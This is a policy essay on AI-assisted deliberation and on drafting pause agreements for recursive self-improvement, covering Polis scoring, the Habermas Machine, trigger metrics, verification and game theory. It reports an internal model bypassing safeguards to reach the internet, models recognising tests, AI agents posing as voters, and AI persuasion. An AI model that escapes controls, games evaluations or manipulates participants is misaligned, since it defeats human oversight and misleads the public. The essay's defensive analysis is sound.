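Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in *Polis* how the software groups participants by their votes. It builds a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, in which 1 means agree, −1 means disagree and 0 means pass. Many participants don't vote on every statement, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven statements. It then uses principal component analysis to find the two dimensions that best capture how people's votes differ, and places everyone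 on a map where people who vote alike are close together. It divides the people on this map into two to five groups. The software doesn't use information about who is an engineer or a trade unionist, so the groups reflect only how people voted.

Polis can then rank statements by how well they do across all the groups. For each group, it estimates the probability that a member would agree:

(agreements + 1) ÷ (votes + 2)

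It multiplies these estimates to get the statement's score. A pass counts as a vote. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in a group has voted, and keep it from jumping to 0 or 1 after a single vote. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, gives the same formula in *Group Informed Consensus*, part of its documentation.

Suppose a consultation on automated AI research has one group of 98 voters and another of 18.

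| Statement | Group of 98 | Group of 18 | Total agreeing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Companies should stop automating AI research until there is a law." | 80 agree (81 ÷ 100 = 0.81) | 9 agree (10 ÷ 20 = 0.50) | 89 | 0.405 |
| "An inspector should approve each model before it helps to build the next." | 64 agree (65 ÷ 100 = 0.65) | 12 agree (13 ÷ 20 = 0.65) | 76 | 0.4225 |

The second statement ranks higher although 13 fewer people support it, because both groups lean towards it. Even a small group can give a statement a low score. If all 98 people in the larger group agreed with something and all 18 in the smaller one disagreed, it would score only about 0.05 (0.99 × 0.05). This scoring is useful for finding a rule that opposing camps might both accept. But vague statements also score well, and "AI should benefit humanity" would probably rank above both of the statements compared here.

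### What else shapes a Polis result

The score depends on how the software groups voters. Polis updates the groups as votes arrive, starting each time from its previous answer, so the final groups depend partly on the order of events. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, it changed in 42 of 112 consultations. The new number isn't necessarily better, but a change can reverse a ranking. Suppose the 98 voters were instead split into two groups, of 58 and 40. If the first statement, about stopping, had 48 and 32 supporters in these groups and the second had 54 and 10, their scores would be about 0.32 and 0.16, which would put the first well ahead without anyone changing a vote. A convener should therefore repeat the analysis with different groupings and report which statements do well in most of them.

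Conveners also shape the result. They wrote a median of 23 opening statements per consultation, and in consultations that kept admitting new statements, they rejected about 45% of the ones participants submitted. Polis does not tell people when a statement is rejected. A convener who rejected "Nobody should build this at all" as off-topic would remove the option of a ban, and readers of the final report might not know.

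The software also selects which statements people see, which matters because the median participant in these open-ended consultations voted on only 15% of those available. Its formula favours statements that people agree with. After ten votes, all else equal, it gives a statement that everyone supports 121 times the weight of one that everyone opposes. From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug gave all statements equal weight. *Computing Consensus* (2026) argues that technologists who claim AI can save democracy, including the makers of Polis, are also producing a particular idea of what democracy is. In Polis, that idea includes the reasonable choice to favour what groups share over what divides them.

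Polis is probably most useful as preparation for a discussion. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes how vTaiwan, a Taiwanese civic forum, used it in a consultation on regulating AI. The software found five opinion groups. Moderators used the results to guide an in-person meeting, inviting people from different groups to explain their reasoning. An assembly on recursive self-improvement could likewise use a Polis consultation to learn which concerns its own members had missed.

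### The Habermas Machine

Polis can only rank statements that people have already written, while the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes new ones. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it mostly on groups of about five people.

Each person first spends five minutes writing an opinion in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. The participants then see the leading drafts, rank them for themselves and write critiques of the winner. The system uses the critiques to write new drafts and repeats the predictions. The participants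 rank the new drafts, then choose between the original winner and the revised one. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 of the groups, one member acted as a human mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the others liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine would beat an experienced facilitator. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer than the human ones but no fairer as summaries.

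Participants' views also converged. The gap between the shares on each side of an issue grew by about eight percentage points, while groups that only read each other's opinions did not converge. But views converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than AI mediation in particular.

The system represented minority opinions well. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the system gave their opinions a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Other systems may do worse. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested language models as summarisers on 3,000 opinions about ten social questions. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions and varied with the order in which the opinions appeared. DeepMind had trained its system for this task and used it on five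 opinions at a time, so its success is little evidence that an ordinary chatbot could fairly summarise 10,000 comments.

Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. It met for three one-hour sessions and heard no experts. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements from the machine had caused such shifts. But the participants received no new evidence, and the machine does not check facts. Many people would start a discussion of recursive self-improvement with wrong ideas about what AI companies do, so a group could agree on a false statement.

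Critics have focused on the kind of agreement the machine produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the philosopher Alessandro Volpe objects that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the system gives humans a secondary role. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that participants cannot interact directly. They can therefore endorse a text without having to answer anyone who disagrees. The developers reply that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes their disagreement, even if it does not match their own view.

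That reply is plausible, but a system that maximises endorsement is still rewarded for text that avoids the hardest question. Someone who wants a ban and someone who builds research agents could both endorse a paragraph about transparency and testing that never mentions whether to stop. An organiser could reduce this problem by asking for three texts, one on common ground and one making each side's best case, and letting each side approve its own.

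Using the machine with larger groups is still mostly an idea. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the text at every level, which matters because it is hard to tell whether a statement based on 1,000 opinions includes some that nobody held. They also warn that statements for large groups might become short and bland.

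### Two consultations about AI

In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, used Polis to ask about 1,000 American adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants in the project, called Collective Constitutional AI, submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers took the statements with the most agreement across groups, rewrote them as principles in a public constitution and trained a model on it. About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, but the public version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. On a standard test, the model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and it did about as well at language and mathematics.

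Anthropic later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. This deserves some credit, because few public consultations have changed a commercial AI model, but one principle is a small change. The participants advised only on how a chatbot should behave, and nobody asked them whether Anthropic should build it or let it build the next model.

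The Collective Intelligence Project has also run Global Dialogues since 2024. Each round asks roughly 1,000 people from around 70 countries about AI. Participants answer in their own words and vote on other people's answers on a platform called Remesh. The usual measure of common ground is the lowest level of agreement in any group, whereas Polis multiplies the groups' levels of agreement together. In the earlier example, the statement about inspectors would score higher by this measure too, 65% against 50%.

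The dialogues reach many countries but few people in each. An average of 14 participants per country gives a margin of error of about 26 percentage points, so the results are too imprecise to establish what people in a single country, such as Kenya or Brazil, think. They are better for comparing large regions or tracking change over time. The project publishes its data, but no government or developer is known to have changed a decision about automated AI research because of the data.

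### Reaching people who would never see the link

The 2021 Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis chose its members through two lotteries. Organisers first selected 100 points on a world map at random, with densely populated areas more likely to be chosen. Local organisations near each point recruited several candidates, often in person. A second lottery then selected 100 members who roughly matched the world's population by region, gender, age, education and attitude to climate change. This method gives China and India about 18 seats each. Local hosts helped members get online and interpreted for them.

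The members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks and presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow that November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres praised the assembly, but no government had promised to respond to it, and there is little sign that it changed the negotiations. The members were still meeting in December, after the conference had ended. An assembly on recursive self-improvement would need governments to promise a response, and would have to finish before the negotiations it wants to influence.

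Translation can change a question's meaning. If the question is whether AI should build its successor "without people directing the work", a translator might replace "directing" with a word closer to "supervising". Someone could then answer "yes" because they imagine a person checking the result. A second translator who hasn't seen the original should translate each version back, and organisers should test the wording on a few speakers of each language. Translations of the answers are harder to check, because there are thousands of answers and AI would probably translate them. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may also be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or another language. A system like the Habermas Machine could therefore give everyone an equal vote but mispredict how some of them would vote.

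About a quarter of the world's people were still offline in 2025, according to the International Telecommunication Union. Statistical weighting cannot fully make up for their absence. Organisers could count each rural participant twice, for example, but farmers with a smartphone may differ from those without one. Local hosts, shared devices and telephone interviews would help more. These methods cost more per person, so a budget may cover only 2,000 participants, but their answers would be better evidence of world opinion than those of 50,000 people who followed a link on social media.

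In some countries, people have reason to hide their views. In experiments published in 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that more than 90% of Chinese respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, compared with between 50% and 70% in a list experiment. In a list experiment, half of the respondents see a list of harmless statements, and the other half see the same list plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. The difference between the two groups' averages shows what share of people agree with the sensitive statement, without revealing any individual's view.

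A consultation could use this method for a statement such as "My government should slow down its own AI companies." It needs a large sample, though, and can't make an open discussion safe. Local hosts could also get into trouble, or could report on the members. Leaving out countries where people cannot speak freely would be simpler, but it would exclude China, which any global slowdown needs. Organisers should avoid collecting names where possible and publish results both with and without those countries.

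### When AI helps to run a deliberation about AI

A convener with 50,000 comments will be tempted to have a model summarise them. If the comments are about whether Anthropic should pause and the model is Claude, Anthropic's own product would be describing public opinion of Anthropic. Even if nobody intended this, Claude could favour Anthropic by writing "some participants worried" where "most participants objected" would be accurate.

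Conveners can test for this by swapping the companies' names in the comments and checking whether the summary becomes more or less favorable. They can also compare summaries from rival developers' models. Neither test would detect a bias that all the models share, such as a general preference for continuing AI development, so people also need to read some of the comments themselves. If 5% of commenters hold a view, a random sample of 300 would estimate that share to within about 2.5 percentage points. But the sample would miss a view held by one in 1,000 about three-quarters of the time, and a rare comment may be important, for example if it comes from the only engineer who noticed a loophole.

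*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports using AI in deliberation but calls for more research on preventing false consensus and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It recommends judging systems by the quality of deliberation rather than by user satisfaction. This matters for summaries because people may well approve of one that flatters them.

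AI agents could also pose as participants. Polis normally recognises people by a browser cookie, so one person or program can easily appear as several. Its scoring gives some protection against a flood of votes from one large group but makes small groups a good target. If six agents copied the voting pattern of the 18-person group in the earlier example but disagreed with the statement about inspectors, the statement's score would fall from 0.4225 to 0.325 (0.65 × 13 ÷ 26). If they joined the larger group instead, it would fall only to about 0.40.

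Giving single-use codes to people chosen by lottery would prevent most of this, but it would exclude anyone else who wants to join. Identity checks would allow open access, but they could put dissidents at risk and exclude people without documents. Neither measure stops a real participant from pasting the question into a chatbot, which is more likely if the organisers pay for each completed survey. The organisers could telephone a few participants at random and ask them to explain their answers. This would catch careless cheating, but not someone who had read the chatbot's answer and adopted it.

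*Habermolt* (2026) explores openly delegating deliberation to AI representatives, because human attention limits how many people can take part. This could work for routine questions, but it would be a poor choice for recursive self-improvement, since nobody could tell whether a recorded view about human control came from the person or the model.

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. AI models told to change people's minds about British policy moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, including four world champions. Of the people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Relative to conversations on unrelated subjects, AI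 also increased charity donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would not help an organiser who collects the final votes an hour after participants have talked to a chatbot. Repeating the vote five months later would help show which changes had lasted, but the evidence participants had studied could be out of date by then.

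A mediator or information assistant is not supposed to persuade anyone, so these results show what AI could do in a consultation rather than what it normally would do. But a developer, government or hacker could change its instructions, and participants would probably not notice. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether people felt it had made things up.

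Conveners could limit an assistant to short, slow messages. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, it was only as persuasive as elite debaters who had trained against it, apparently because it could make fewer claims. That is still far more persuasive than a neutral assistant should be. Limiting it to an agreed evidence file and checking a sample of its conversations would catch many false claims, though it could still mislead people by choosing which true claims to mention. Telling participants that they are talking to AI is honest, but previous research has not found that such labels make messages less persuasive.

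The most informative safeguard is to randomly assign some participants to deliberate with human facilitators and no AI, using the same evidence. With 500 people in each group, chance could produce a gap of about six percentage points in their final votes. A larger gap would suggest that the AI had affected the result. It would not show which group had judged better, because the AI might have explained the subject more clearly or just argued more persuasively. The convener should therefore publish both results.

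## Writing a coordination option: triggers, checks and conditions for ending it

Even if an assembly or consultation clearly asks for a slower pace, somebody has to turn the request into terms that a developer could keep or break. Developers could start drafting these terms before any government acts. When John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from employees of frontier developers, he said he would like developers to do this.

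### What the text has to settle

A usable text needs five parts besides the trigger, the conditions for ending a pause and the adjudicator that Favaro and Clark asked for. It has to name the parties and specify what happens when a newcomer reaches the frontier. It has to list the covered activities, because a company that has only promised to stop training can carry on with experiments. It has to set out what stops, for how long and what may continue. It also needs a method of verification and a response to breaches.

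The parts of a coordination option have to fit each other. A rule that no AI may choose a research direction covers the right activity, but nobody can check it by counting chips. A limit on the size of training runs is much easier to check, but a company could obey it while AI directed all its smaller experiments.

The adjudicator needs a deadline for ruling and a default outcome if it misses that deadline. If the default is to end the pause, the paused developer gains by submitting more evidence than the adjudicator can review in time. If the default is to continue the pause, a rival that is behind gains by doing the same. Extending the pause once, for a fixed period, limits what either can gain by stalling.

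An option that pauses development should also specify how developers use the time. Amodei considers a slower pace worthwhile only if companies use it to strengthen safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. An option could require every paused developer to publish figures like these.

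### From shared numbers to a ban

Under the least demanding option, developers would only have to publish the same measurements as each other. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay from OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives scores for the company's models since GPT-3.5. He acknowledges that the scores show competitors where OpenAI stands, but publishing them does not oblige anyone to stop anything.

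Incident notices are somewhat more demanding. A developer would tell the others when a model escapes its test environment or shows a dangerous new ability. The notice could lead to lawsuits and bad press, and rivals would learn from it that the ability is within reach.

Under an agreed pace, every developer waits for a set time between generations, such as Anthropic's voluntary 14 days or Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days. Suppose a developer trains a new frontier model every 120 days, and each model has to help build the next. A 14-day wait would cut the number of generations a year from about 3.0 to 2.7, and a 90-day wait to 1.7. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

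A company that signs a conditional pause doesn't have to give up anything until the trigger occurs, but may then have to give up a great deal. This makes a conditional pause easier to sign than an agreed pace, but signing one is also weaker evidence that the company will comply.

A legal prohibition is the most demanding option. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts one under which states would ban large-scale training and restrict research that would advance frontier AI or undermine verification. Medium-scale training would still be allowed, and inspectors would check that it used only approved methods. States would respond to violations first with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They would build up to the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, as states usually have in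 arms control.

Starting small is sensible because a pause needs measurements that developers don't yet share. But companies may stop there and treat a published score as proof of responsibility, so a staged agreement should include dates for deciding whether to move to the next stage.

### Coordinated pausing

Early in 2023, an open letter asked all developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, whatever those systems could do. Later that year, *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett) proposed pausing in response to test results instead. Under this proposal, when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too. The first developer then investigates and adds safeguards, and all of them resume only when they reach a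 safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has authority.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks compliance | Who permits resumption | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Only whistleblowers and public pressure | Each developer for itself | Nobody can enforce it |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers | The developers together | A company can pay the penalty and carry on |
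| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | Developers must trust one body with a lot of power |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | A regulator | Laws take time, and companies may lobby to weaken them |

They considered the mutual auditor the best compromise between what would help society and what developers might accept, and wanted a legal requirement eventually. With one auditor, every developer faces the same tests and thresholds. The auditor can also notify other developers without rivals talking to each other, which may reduce antitrust problems.

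The dangers that Alaga and Schuett had in mind in 2023, such as models that help build biological weapons, become worse when a company releases the model. With recursive self-improvement, the danger can begin when the company uses the model internally, so keeping it unreleased is not enough. Alaga and Schuett were less certain that developers should pause related research than that developers should stop publishing it, but for recursive self-improvement the research is the main thing to pause.

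OpenAI said that it stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models in September 2026, after an internal model bypassed safeguards to gain unauthorised internet access. The company said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Nothing obliged other developers to stop, so the pause was unilateral.

One of the paper's assumptions has not lasted. Alaga and Schuett thought fears of China catching up were overblown, partly because Chinese companies had little incentive to build frontier language models. By July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap. Tests have also become less dependable. In 2023, the worry was that developers would train their models to pass them. Pachocki now expects models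 to get better at recognising when they are being tested, so a dangerous model might pass even if its developer is honest.

### Choosing a trigger

The share of research led by AI is the candidate trigger closest to what people fear about full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic uses its own models to measure this share. A developer could lower the figure by splitting an AI-led project into many small tasks and having a researcher nominally choose each one. Outside evaluators would have to trace whole projects, including who first proposed them, before anyone could rely on this trigger.

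Measured acceleration is harder to fake because outsiders such as METR can calculate it from test scores. But it depends on which models the developer hands over. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier pace. If the trigger had been 1.8, a company could have stayed below it by withholding those models. The measure also needs several models from before and after a change, so it can only show an acceleration that has been under way for some time.

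METR also measures the length of software tasks that models can complete, based on how long people need for the same tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 13 times the lower one, or about 3.7 doublings, which equals about 15 months of progress at the current rate of one doubling every four months. A developer could make the estimate more uncertain by submitting a model with poor tools or too little computing time.

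Other critics question what task length means. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the usual figure requires models to succeed only half the time and covers only software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are contrived and that the people whose times set the scale are a small, biased sample. These are good reasons not to treat a 12-hour score as the ability to do a person's job. They matter less for a trigger, which only has to rank models consistently, but an error of 15 months is too large even for a trigger.

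### OpenAI's proposed limit

OpenAI favours a measure from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. To calculate log-perplexity, a developer takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability of each correct token)

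A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would score 0, so lower is better. On a dataset taken from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models typically gave the correct token probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, which would put that probability at about 50%, though he doesn't know what the abilities will be.

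Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it would start. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman hopes to discuss the measure under the White House accord, which is not legally enforceable.

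The first limit could matter soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's scores fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and have fallen by 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's method of measuring the scores may have produced the sudden change, and OpenAI concedes that the dataset is small.

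Perplexity has a practical advantage over the other triggers because developers can watch it fall during training and could stop a run before it crossed the limit. A test of what a finished model can do comes too late to stop the run.

The biggest weakness of a perplexity limit is that it does not cover anything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Companies developed reasoning models in that time, and a limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress. Pachocki admits this weakness, and also that different developers' scores are hard to compare, that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows the lowest achievable score.

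A developer could also change its score without changing its model's ability. Suppose a model's total loss on a 1,000-token passage is 760, for a score of 0.76. If the developer switched to longer tokens, the same passage might contain only 900, and the same total loss would give a score of 0.84, further above a limit of 0.70. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would prevent this. A developer could also leave most code out of pretraining and add it later, so that the model scored badly on a test made of code. An independent auditor should therefore run the test on secret, varied text and repeat it after later training.

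The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* raises doubts about whether Anthropic and open-weight developers would accept a shared cap. Anthropic prefers capability tests but, Mowshowitz complains, has not named a specific alternative.

No single measure is good enough, so an option could combine two. Suppose each catches 80% of dangerous cases and raises a false alarm in 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If either can trigger a pause, the pair catches 96% of dangerous cases but raises false alarms in 19% of harmless ones. If both are required, false alarms fall to 1%, but the pair catches only 64% of dangerous cases. Engineers can estimate these rates, but a citizens' assembly or a legislature should choose between the two rules.

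### When keeping the agreement pays

Axios calls the developers' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if neither does. The payoffs below are invented, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore races either way. B reasons the same way, so each gets 1, when each would have gotten 3 if both had paused.

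Detection can change this. Suppose B discovers a breach with probability *p* and responds by racing too, which leaves the cheater with 1 instead of 4. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*, on average. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so it is at least as good as cheating when *p* is one-third or more.

The one-third threshold assumes that B finds out early enough to wipe out the cheater's lead. If a cheater who gets caught keeps a head start worth 2, cheating yields 4 − 2*p*, and *p* has to be at least one-half. If the head start is worth 3, detection has to be certain. An inspection that finds a secret project after a year may therefore be worth much less than one that finds it after a month.

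This problem can get worse during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which computing power keeps growing while the frontier stands still, so a secret project needs less and less time to catch up, and the other side has less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can last 18.9 months. It can last 25.5 months if the two sides do matched safety research that each can verify, and 31.8 months if the cost of monitoring is also halved. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but a pause that relies on the same inspections for years will probably become easier to break.

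Detection matters less if both sides would rather pause together than race alone. Suppose racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the winner would also suffer if it lost control of its AI. If A thinks B will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worth 3*q* to A, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Even without any detection, pausing is then at least as good as racing when *q* is at least one-half. This is the stag hunt that Landemore and Tang described, in which the parties need assurance more than punishment.

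Assurance is harder to obtain with more parties. If there are five developers and any one of them could spoil the pause by racing, each has to believe that all four others will pause. If the developers decide independently, each of those four must be about 84% likely to pause for there to be a 50% chance that they all do (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5).

### Conitzer's analysis

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who studies game theory, shows in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the type of game depends on how dangerous people think recursive self-improvement is. In his model, a party gains 1 by starting a self-improvement process, and each process does expected damage *r* to both parties. If both start one, each gets 1 − 2*r*. If neither does, both get 0.

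Within this model, the parties face a prisoner's dilemma only when *r* is between ½ and 1, as at *r* = ¾. At *r* = ¼, starting benefits both parties, so neither has a reason to want a pause. At *r* = 3/2, starting is a bad choice even for a party that cares only about itself.

Conitzer then considers the case where a second process adds no danger, because either all such processes end in disaster or none do. If *r* is 3/2, this produces a stag hunt. Each party prefers to hold back if the other does, but if the other has already started, it might as well start too and get the benefits. He compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if the other didn't, but both may light one out of habit, because the candles used to be small.

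Under his payoffs, holding back makes sense in this stag hunt when the other party is at least 1/*r* likely to do the same. That threshold is two-thirds at *r* = 3/2 and one-third at *r* = 3, so parties who fear the technology more need less trust in each other. Evidence about the danger could help an agreement as much as better inspections would, since a government that believes *r* is ¼ has no reason to want the pause to succeed.

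### Checking that work has stopped

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides verification into three tasks: locating the computers used for AI, checking that known computers are not doing a large training run, and checking that the results of model tests are authentic.

Inspectors could locate large data centres through chip sales, electricity use, satellite images and visits, but missing even a small share of chips matters. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors account for 99% of them. If the missing 10,000 were Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, they could perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month. In two months, they could roughly match outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4. GPT-4 is far behind the current frontier, but better algorithms would let a secret project get more from the same chips.

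Checking what known computers are doing is harder. Training usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering customers' questions requires much less communication. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between groups of chips. They could also record some of the work and rerun it to check it against the company's description. However, reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers, so it can look like ordinary use. Rerunning the work may also expose the company's secrets to inspectors. Chips that securely report their own use would help, but nobody has shown that they could withstand tampering by a state that physically controls them.

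To check test results, an auditor has to know that the model it tested is the one the company uses. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing hashes of the two models' weights, the numbers set during training. A hash is a kind of digital fingerprint. This comparison is feasible with today's methods, but developers often update their models, and each update would change the hash. An auditor would need to decide which changes are large enough to require a new test.

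Research is the hardest activity to verify, because an algorithmic idea can fit in a notebook. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) separates controlled research, which inspectors monitor, from banned research. It notes that researchers need computing power to test ideas, that few people can currently advance the frontier, and that AI is likely to automate much of the work. For now, inspectors could focus on a fairly small number of experts. If AI takes over their work, interviewing them will reveal less, but more of the research will take place on computers that inspectors can monitor.

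Companies that agree to be checked could start now with embedded evaluators, computing records and protected whistleblowers. Together, these would probably reveal a large breach at a company that had let the evaluators in. They would be much less likely to reveal a secret government project, which the draft international agreement lists as one way it could fail.

### Deciding when a pause should end

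In October 2026, at an event held by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that was asked to list specific, achievable conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. One person refused to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. Over two sessions, the others filled a spreadsheet with conditions, which included fewer cyber vulnerabilities and a deep understanding of how to align more advanced systems. Another condition was that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

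Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so much because people had different outcomes in mind. A forum could deal with this by stating, for each condition, the danger it is meant to prevent and the test for whether developers have met it. A condition that nobody can test should go to the legislature as a reason for caution, since an adjudicator could not rule on it.

Alaga and Schuett suggest a higher standard for resuming than the one that triggered the pause, with more demanding and varied tests. They also warn that capabilities may jump suddenly after a pause, because researchers may improve their algorithms while they wait. If efficiency doubled during a pause, the first training run afterwards would have the effect of one twice as large. Developers should therefore resume in steps, testing after each one.

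### The gain-of-function pause, 2014–2017

The US government's pause on funding certain virus experiments shows how these parts can work together. The experiments were gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. In 2011, two teams reported making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox. On 17 October 2014, the White House announced a pause in new funding for some of this research while experts assessed its risks and benefits.

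The pause covered experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It did not cover most studies of natural strains. The government also asked researchers to voluntarily suspend similar ongoing work, whoever funded it. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later let ten of them continue, including some that involved animal models of MERS needed to test treatments and vaccines. An AI pause would need a similar procedure for exceptions, particularly for tests that deliberately draw out dangerous behaviour. Alaga and Schuett compare these tests to gain-of-function research.

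The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity led the deliberation, and the National Academies held two public meetings. The company Gryphon Scientific assessed the risks and benefits in a report of more than 1,000 pages. The report mostly compared the risks of different experiments rather than estimating the overall chance of a pandemic, so it could not by itself show how much risk was acceptable. In May 2016, the board concluded that only a small subset of the research needed extra oversight.

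White House guidance in January 2017 let agencies end the pause once they had adopted a suitable review procedure. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted one on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. Reviewers would consider, among other things, whether the benefits of an experiment justified its risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The pause therefore ended when the government had a procedure for judging experiments, whether or not the experiments had become safer. That may be a reasonable condition, but a forum that chooses one like it should say so openly.

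Critics objected that the rules applied only to work the government funded, and that the department kept its reviewers' names and reasoning secret. In 2019, the public learned that the department had approved two bird flu projects without announcing the decisions. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby protested that outsiders could not judge whether the reviews were sound. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that the department had not defined "reasonably anticipated", the phrase that determined which experiments it reviewed. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another pause on funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

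The 2014 pause lasted 38 months, longer than cooperation lasts in any of Gan's examples. Virologists who depended on NIH grants could not easily continue in secret, but a frontier developer with its own money and chips might be able to. An AI pause would therefore need its review procedure ready before the trigger occurs.

### An illustrative option

No developer or government has proposed the text below, and its numbers are only starting points for discussion. The text combines a perplexity limit with a finding about who directs the research. Without government action, the pause could last at most 12 months, well within the 18.9 months in Gan's first example.

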